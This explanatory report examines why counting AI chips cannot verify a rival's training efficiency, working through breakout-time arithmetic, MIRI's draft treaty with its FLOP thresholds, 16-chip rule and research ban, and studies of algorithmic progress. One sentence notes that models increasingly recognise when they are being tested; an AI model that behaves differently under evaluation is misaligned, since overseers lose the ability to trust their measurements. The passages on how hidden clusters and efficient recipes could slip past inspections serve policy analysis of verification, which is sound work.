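# Why counting AI chips does not reveal how efficiently a rival trains its models

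## What a chip count shows and what it leaves out

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others keep to the limits. Most detailed proposals for verification rely on AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run their models. Researchers have worked out how governments could locate these chips, count them and monitor their use, often with an agreement between the United States and China in mind. A government can learn from a chip count how much computing hardware a rival holds, but not how much capability the rival's developers get out of each chip, because that depends on methods that exist as code and know-how. One country can therefore be much closer than another to building a prohibited AI system even if both have the same number of chips.

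### Training and the FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs data through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Most of the work is usually pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses. Running the finished model is called inference.

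A model's training compute is the number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on a computer, used to train it. As a rule of thumb, a language model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of word fragments it processes in training, according to *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing.

When a developer keeps those figures private, an outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware. Training compute equals the number of chips, times the hours they ran, times their peak speed, times utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, its 2020 image model, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which peaks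 at 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilisation and estimated the total at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Newer chips are faster and countries own a mix of chip types, so analysts convert them all into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The H100 performs around 10^15 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

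### Why inspectors can count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) attributes the appeal of chips to four properties: outsiders can detect them, owners can keep others from using them, anyone can count them, and few companies supply them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* relies on much the same list.

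Large data centres are the easiest to detect. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would draw close to 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American households. It would need cooling equipment, a grid connection and buildings the size of several football fields. Sastry and colleagues concede that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, although nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote.

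Inspectors can also count chips through the supply chain, starting at the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres. In the low-technology version of their scheme, inspectors visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they had physical access.

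Even without access, outsiders can estimate chip counts fairly well. Epoch AI used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Most of its ranges for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate. Epoch AI also found that five American companies held 71 percent of the world total in the last quarter of 2025. Sales records identify the buyer, but somebody still has to establish where the chips are now.

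### Why the training recipe leaves no comparable trace

The training recipe is everything, apart from hardware, that determines what a training run yields. It includes the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the data, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the code and the post-training methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a recipe yields per FLOP, relative to a stated reference recipe. A recipe with an efficiency of five needs one-fifth as many FLOPs as the reference recipe to reach the same capability.

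Unlike chips, ideas and data can be used by one party without depriving another. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". Once an idea or dataset has been published or stolen, copying it costs almost nothing and recalling the original achieves nothing. Their example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, observes that chips and data centres are the only research input with a notable physical footprint, and that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. A country could acquire a much better training recipe in an afternoon without buying or building anything that a rival could notice.

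A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how much changes to the training recipe can speed up training on fixed hardware. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as they can, always on eight H100s, so the chip count stays the same as the training time falls. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed 77 successive records and found that training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. By May 2026, djdumpling and two classmates on a university course had cut the record to 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

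METR attributes a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup to changes that it rates as shallow or moderate, such as adopting a newly released software library. One deeper idea, an optimiser called Muon, was later used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large models from Chinese companies, which is an example of the copy problem across borders. The 31-fold figure is a poor guide to differences between national programmes, though. The contest model has only 124 million parameters, tricks that help at that size may fail at larger ones, and some of the speedup came from keeping the chips busier rather than from learning more per operation.

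The research behind a better recipe is also hard to detect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the hardware used to develop each from its original publication. Researchers could have developed about half of them under a cap of eight H100s. The estimates are lower bounds, since publications leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale. Scher adds that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint, so anyone pushing the frontier eventually needs bigger and more visible runs. Those runs make research easier to detect at a laboratory with no declared chips, but much less so at one that tests its ideas inside a declared data centre, where a new recipe doesn't change the number of chips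 or, in any obvious way, the electricity bill.

### Effective compute

Analysts combine hardware and recipe in a single quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Written out in full:

Effective compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency

An outsider's knowledge of the five factors is very uneven.

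| Factor | Status | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Measurable | Declarations, sales records, inspections |
| Operations per second per chip | Measurable | Manufacturers' specifications and tests |
| Utilisation | Can be bounded | Typically 30 to 50 percent; never above 100 |
| Time | Can be bounded | Dates of inspections, logs of chip use |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Invisible from hardware | Nothing that a chip inspection records |

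Utilisation is uncertain but bounded, since a developer at 30 percent could improve at most 3.3-fold before reaching the hardware's limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for chip time, in which a data centre logs what its chips do, inspectors check the log, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Outsiders can attempt a rough version. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute leading developers devote to research, training and inference. Algorithmic efficiency has no comparable upper limit, and no comparable log exists for it.

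Two hypothetical countries each declare 100,000 H100s and run them at 40 percent utilisation. Inspectors confirm that each performs about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Country A uses the reference training recipe. Country B's recipe is five times as efficient, solely because of better code and data, so it produces 6.3 × 10^27 units of effective compute. To match that, country A would need 400,000 more chips and about 550 megawatts of additional power, which other countries would notice.

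A chip count from last year may also be badly out of date as a measure of what the chips can produce, even if the count itself is still correct. In *GATE*, better hardware raises the output only of chips that a country has yet to buy, while better software raises the output of every chip it already owns.

Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses improvements that work better at one scale of computing than at another. Country B's recipe might multiply effective compute by five on a large run but only by two on a small one, or greatly improve performance in programming but not in biology. Any statement about a rival's efficiency therefore needs to specify the task, the scale and the recipe used for comparison.

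### Breakout time

Governments care about these quantities because of breakout time, the time a party would need to reach a prohibited capability after deciding to break the agreement. In its simplest form:

Breakout time = effective compute required ÷ effective compute per year

If the prohibited system requires 2.5 × 10^27 units of effective compute, a number chosen only for illustration, country A would need about two years to train it, while country B would need just under five months. If inspectors came once a year, country B could start and finish training between two visits. An error in the chip count would change the breakout time less. If country A had 1.5 times as many chips as inspectors believed, its breakout time would fall from two years to about 16 months.

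The formula is crude because it assumes that a country puts all its chips on the forbidden run on the first day and needs no preparation. Still, a difference of a few months can decide whether an agreement is worth signing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. It distinguishes the capability gap between them, the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and the catch-up time (how long the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped). Catch-up time is closely related to breakout time. In the paper's illustrative calibration, the capability gap stays constant throughout the pause, but catch-up time drops from 12 months to 5.74 over two years because both sides keep adding chips. Voluntary cooperation can no longer be supported once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. With margins this small,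 a fivefold error about a rival's training recipe could mean that catch-up time is already below that threshold when the agreement is signed.

### Today's efficiency, its growth and sudden jumps

People discussing a rival's "algorithmic progress" often conflate three unknowns: how efficient its training methods are today, how fast they are improving, and whether a sudden jump is coming.

The rival's efficiency today is a single multiplier, the factor of five in the example. An analyst could in principle determine it by thoroughly examining the rival's code, data and training logs. Field-wide statistics would not reveal it, because two countries might improve at the same pace for a decade and remain a factor of five apart.

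The faster training efficiency improves, the sooner such a look becomes outdated. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. Even at the bottom of that range, a year-old measurement of a rival's efficiency would be off by a factor of three. Improvement during the breakout also shortens it. If B is the breakout time if the training recipe stayed the same, and efficiency instead grows at a steady continuous rate g, the breakout time becomes ln(1 + gB) ÷ g. Country A's two years shrink to between twelve and thirteen months if its recipe gets three times better each year, and to about six and a half months at a factor of 60. This calculation values each FLOP at the efficiency of the recipe in use on the day it is performed. It also assumes that a country in breach of an agreement improves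 as fast as the open field did, which is generous. Scher guesses that a ban on frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Past rates of progress don't help predict a sudden jump. Barnett lists new paradigms separately from continued algorithmic progress, but allows for a spectrum between them that includes the recent practice of letting models reason for longer at inference. A jump can start with small experiments. Those in the original 2017 paper on the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, according to the catalogue of 36 innovations. A single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do that much computation in about 28 hours. Showing the architecture's value took far larger runs, and a country that made a comparable discovery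 under an agreement would also need to test it at scale.

A jump in training efficiency would also make chips harder to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement measures, identifies hidden capacity as the part of the problem most likely to become unmanageable as algorithms improve, because a dangerous system then needs less hardware. After a fivefold gain, 20,000 hidden chips can do as much training as 100,000 could before, so inspectors have to search for sites they could previously ignore.

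## A draft treaty built on chip counts

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published a complete draft of a chip-based agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. They also recognise that a limit on computing would fail if training methods kept improving, so much of the draft deals with efficiency that inspectors can't see.

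### The limits on training

The agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. New training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, while smaller runs don't. The agreement also bans developers from using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so governments can't prevent people from using them but might prevent large modifications.

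These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By 2025 around 30 models had passed 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. The *Summary* repeats the original thresholds, and Scher and colleagues kept them in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

A developer who wants approval for a training run must first submit all its code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP the run will use, to a new agency called the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The agency can then request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

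To catch illegal runs, inspectors monitor what the chips in declared data centres are doing. They can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared workloads to check the declarations. If they can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch those chips off. Occasional visits would not be enough, since a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

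The Coalition Technical Body also proposes changes to the thresholds. Its Director-General can change one immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and either can veto a change. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let a majority of a 15-member council decide. The two-member council is probably easier for the great powers to accept, but a member that had secretly found a better training recipe could use its veto to keep the thresholds too high.

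### The 16-chip rule

Under the draft treaty, countries must register every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection or work together on a task. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and list the type, number and location of the chips. They must then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The memory limit, which the earlier draft lacked, is meant to stop developers from spreading an illegal training run across many small clusters.

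Inspectors would check the register against sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with people who build data centres. They would start with the largest sites. The plan is to monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest could take two years.

If a country suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher points out in his 2026 study of research restrictions that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no such veto. However, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under that convention.

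Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips.

### What a better recipe does to the limits

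The 16-chip rule is meant to make illegal training on unregistered hardware too slow to be worthwhile. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so they would take five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and 50 percent utilisation. They consider two years "somewhat impractical" for a cheat, and MIRI adds that such a long run would be unprecedented and might be detected.

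With a recipe ten times as efficient, a developer needs only 10^23 FLOP to get the same result. That takes 16 chips about six months at 40 percent utilisation, or 73 days on the more optimistic assumptions. The run would fall below the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the ban, but the developer would still break the rules by not seeking approval. With a recipe 100 times as efficient, the run would take 10^22 FLOP and between one and three weeks. It would need neither registered chips nor approval, and the developer would have broken only one specific limit, the one on research.

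A cheat could also hide more chips. The table uses the draft's own assumptions about speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to the same result with a recipe ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 73 days |
| 100 | Becoming difficult | 117 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 28 hours |
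| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 hours |

A tenfold gain in training efficiency helps a covert project as much as having ten times as many hidden chips, but it gives inspectors no additional hardware to find.

Progress across the whole field causes a similar problem. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To offer the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. MIRI estimates that 0.2 of an H100 is roughly the capacity of an ordinary personal computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. If the compute needed fell 60-fold each year, as MIRI suggested a month after publishing the draft, the limit would reach the level of a personal computer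 within about a year.

### Keeping efficiency constant

The draft's first response to uncertainty about efficiency is to set the thresholds low. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It also says that governments adopting the thresholds would be gambling that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the recipes available when the agreement starts, and that illegal research afterwards won't make 10^22 FLOP enough.

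DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took only about three times the 10^24 limit to train. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match it within the limit by August 2026. MIRI anticipated some of this and set the thresholds for an agreement that it imagined taking effect in one to two years.

If the thresholds turn out to be too high, the Coalition Technical Body can lower them. It would test models from declared training runs for signs that developers are getting more capability from the same number of FLOP. But declared runs may use only approved techniques, so these tests would mostly measure training methods that the body already knows. A country with a better method could keep it out of its declared runs.

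The agreement therefore also bans research that raises efficiency. Article VIII covers training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" it requires. It also covers better AI chips and methods of training across scattered sites. Countries may not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and they must monitor a second category of research that remains legal. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics, is exempt as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

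If the ban worked, algorithmic efficiency would stay roughly constant, so a limit in FLOP would continue to correspond to about the same level of AI capability. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for wanting this. First, steady algorithmic progress would gradually undermine the thresholds. Second, a sudden advance could undermine them with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need far less hardware than today's.

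To support the ban, the Coalition Technical Body also keeps a list of approved training techniques, and any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. If inspectors find an unfamiliar method in the code, they have evidence of illegal research. And a country can't openly use a secret training method on its biggest clusters.

The other measure is to track researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, monitor where they are employed and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

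None of this removes a difference in efficiency that exists when the agreement is signed. Suppose one country's developers have an unpublished training recipe five times as efficient as their rivals'. They could propose its techniques for the approved list, which would reveal them, or keep them secret for a breakout. The draft requires a register of chips but not of training methods.

### How well governments could verify a research ban

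Governments could not verify the research ban nearly as well as the limit on chips, partly because efficiency research often needs less hardware than the agreement lets people keep unregistered. Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and registration starts only above 16. Scher, one of the draft's four authors, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

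His 2026 study covers 28 ways to enforce or verify such a ban. At declared organisations, he favours automated checks of code and of what people ask AI models to do. An AI reviewer could report a suspected violation without showing trade secrets to foreign inspectors, although the inspectors would need proof that the reviewer had seen all the relevant code. For covert projects, he relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Reviewing the code of declared training runs would stop a covert project from scaling up its discoveries on monitored chips, but the project could still use its own chips.

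One of the 28 mechanisms comes close to measuring efficiency directly. If an agreement holds both compute and research constant, an unexplained improvement in a country's models suggests that somebody has broken it. Scher warns that testing for such improvements could only prompt further investigation. Inspectors need access to the model, which a covert project would never give them. Researchers can't yet predict reliably how a model's inputs affect its abilities, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

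The small number of experts will also become less of an advantage for inspectors. Most AI research now takes both skilled people and chips, but Scher observes that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project needs only chips. Inspectors would then learn little from interviews and employment records and would have to find the secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

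Even a successful investigation would give a government less information than a chip inspection does. Inspectors who miss some chips can still estimate how many there might be. A whistleblower might reveal that a secret laboratory exists without knowing whether its recipe is twice or twenty times as efficient as the public one, so the government would know that the agreement had been broken but not how much time it had left.

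Overall, Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be. He and his colleagues had already conceded that a small group working on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. They also accept that some progress may continue whatever the agreement prohibits.

A ban could make a FLOP limit last much longer even if it didn't stop every experiment. If research effort fell to 10 percent of its earlier level, the top of Scher's speculative range, and the growth rate of efficiency fell in proportion, a threefold annual gain would become about 12 percent a year. A tenfold improvement would then take 21 years instead of two. If the annual gain had been 60-fold, the same improvement would take between five and six years instead of seven months. Assuming proportionality is crude, and a government that put its best researchers in one secret laboratory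 could do much better than the average.

### The alternative of lowering the cap

A treaty could instead leave research alone and keep reducing the amount of compute it allows. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) took this approach two years before the MIRI draft. Its treaty also bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards for those above 10^21. Countries must report large concentrations of advanced hardware, although the text doesn't define "large".

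The first article of Miotti's draft treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that either raises AI capabilities or cuts the computation, data, time or cost of developing advanced systems. But no article restricts research that produces such improvements. Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time, so Article III provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the 10^24 threshold. A future international agency would take over adjusting it.

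This avoids the difficulty of policing research, although a cap might also slow research by limiting large experiments. But the treaty gives the conference no method for working out how far to lower the threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 by 2026 to rule out the same capabilities. At that rate, the MIRI draft's limit in 2025 was nine times as permissive as Miotti's identical limit in 2023.

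Delegates in Geneva could use published research to estimate the progress of public training methods, but they would have no comparable evidence about a recipe that one country was keeping secret. If that recipe were ten times as efficient as the public ones, the cap would be ten times too high for that country. Lowering the cap for everyone would penalise the countries without the recipe, and those countries could not know that the change was necessary.

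### Objections to banning research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They defend it as a practical necessity because AI will keep improving through better algorithms if governments limit only hardware. They hope the ban can be narrow enough to have little effect outside AI.

How narrow the research ban would be depends on where governments draw the line. A technique that makes training a medical model more efficient may do the same for a general-purpose one. The draft leaves such cases to a division of the Coalition Technical Body, which would answer researchers' questions and revise the boundary as the field changes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration already does something similar for nuclear secrets. Scher's 2026 study deliberately leaves open which research to ban, but inspectors would need a fairly precise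 answer to identify a violation.

American courts might also object. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. MIRI published a separate paper in September 2025 on the constitutional challenges that limits on AI research could face.

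Other critics argue that a research ban would slow down the work needed to make advanced AI safe, since researchers learn from experiments on more capable models. They include some supporters of Plan A, a rival proposal for continued development under international control. The draft treaty allows exemptions for safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP. But Scher and colleagues reject building more powerful systems to help solve the safety problem. They think those systems might be impossible to control, and call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble".

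Monitoring researchers could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than monitoring would, possibly in the hands of fewer than ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral oversight. Scher still lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the main dangers of the mechanisms he studied.

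A more drastic agreement could destroy the chips and rely less on a research ban, because a better training recipe is of little use without hardware to run it on. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against destroying the chips because people would lose AI services they already use, and because they believe governments can track the chips and verify how they are used. A country that breaks out of their agreement therefore starts with its data centres intact, and how long it needs depends partly on a training recipe that the other side has never seen.

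## Estimates of how fast the whole field becomes more efficient

A government that can't see a rival's training recipe could assume that the recipe improves at the field's average rate. Researchers have been estimating that rate since 2020, mostly from published models. The threefold annual gain in the MIRI draft is close to the best-known result, but other estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Recent experiments suggest that there is no single rate, because a recipe's efficiency depends on how much compute the developer has.

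### The compute needed for a fixed result

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute newer methods needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that identified objects in photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1 percent of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from public code and noted when each one reached that accuracy. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed up to that point. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the whole period.

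Small training choices affected the estimate. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts its parameters. This often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of two to four.

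The estimated rate depends even more on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed to classify 60 percent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 percent halved every 20 days.

### The regression behind the eight-month figure

Few language models perform equally well, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead of direct comparisons. They analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted standard collections of text. The score is the loss, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the words that actually come next. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss (L) from the number of parameters (N) and the amount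 of training data (D):

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as a developer adds parameters and data, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly.

Ho and colleagues then assumed that better recipes make each parameter and each piece of data more useful, by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date (Y):

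Effective N = N × e^(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

Effective D = D × e^(β′ × (Y − Y₀))

Ho and colleagues put these effective quantities into the scaling law and found the values that best fit the data. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model with the same parameters and data, the difference appears in the regression as an effect of time. They interpret this residual, the part of performance that the measured inputs don't explain, as algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rates α′ and β′ add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

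Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

This uncertainty compounds over the years. Country A in the earlier example needed two years for its prohibited training run. If it spent three years improving its recipe at the central rate, without adding chips, it could do the same run in 37 days. The run would take about four months at the slow end of the interval and three days at the fast end.

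Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues were cautious about this number because they hadn't observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They suspected some innovations help only at certain scales. They also couldn't separate better algorithms from better data, and they left out post-training.

### Bias from differences between developers

The regression assumes that all developers have equally good recipes in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this assumption is hard to believe and could distort the estimate in either direction.

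Developers with better recipes may also use more data, perhaps because small experiments have convinced them that a big training run will be worthwhile. Their models improve for both reasons, but the regression attributes all the improvement to data and so underestimates progress in recipes. Conversely, a company whose recipe already puts it ahead of its competitors may have less reason to collect more data. Data then seems less useful than it is, and the regression overestimates progress in recipes.

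The bias could be large. In experiments that keep the recipe fixed, β, the exponent for data, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that their rate could be nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, efficiency would double about every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Whitfill stresses that the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

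Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. A true growth rate of 45 percent a year appeared as 16.5 percent when better recipes tended to go with more data, and as 93 percent when they tended to go with less. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, later called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

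Correcting the bias would improve only the estimate of the field's average. A verifier needs to know how far each developer is above or below the trend, and Whitfill also adds a term for this to the equation.

### Testing the recipe piece by piece

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used experiments to find where a 22,000-fold gain could have come from. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older recipe's performance.

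The researchers began with ablation experiments, in which they replaced one component of a model at a time and measured the effect. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, no single change doubled efficiency. A newer way of encoding word positions improved it by a factor of 1.44, a newer optimiser by 1.67, and a better arrangement of the steps that keep the network's internal values stable by 1.87.

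The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution.

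Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research for three improvements that they couldn't easily test. These were better data (about 3-fold), better ways of dividing text into fragments (1.6-fold), and mixture of experts (2-fold), a design that activates only part of the network for each fragment. With these included, the total gain came to about 76-fold. The regression implied a gain roughly 290 times larger.

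They then trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, at a range of sizes, to see whether the gap between them changed with scale. The avoidable part of the loss fell as a power of compute for both, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's efficiency advantage therefore grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. At the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017, it would have been about 77-fold. A "retro" Transformer without four of the later improvements had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, so those improvements probably helped about equally at every size.

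A second change also depended on scale. In 2020 an influential study advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that they should instead increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that following the older advice loses more efficiency in larger training runs, although they don't know how many developers followed it.

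They extrapolated all of this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Larger at greater scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | Little or not at all |
| Total | 3,360 | |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Better data or many small innovations might explain the remaining gap to 22,000, which is a factor of 6.5.

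The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 models. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test different datasets, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the progress others have attributed to algorithms.

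### Efficiency depends on scale and on the reference model

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single number can't describe a recipe's efficiency. They instead use a function, f(C), where a developer who needs C FLOP with the old recipe needs C ÷ f(C) with the new one. Their exponents imply that the early Transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute.

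Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from larger compute budgets. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold each year. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose training compute grows at that rate. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year, even without new algorithms. But compared with ordinary Transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

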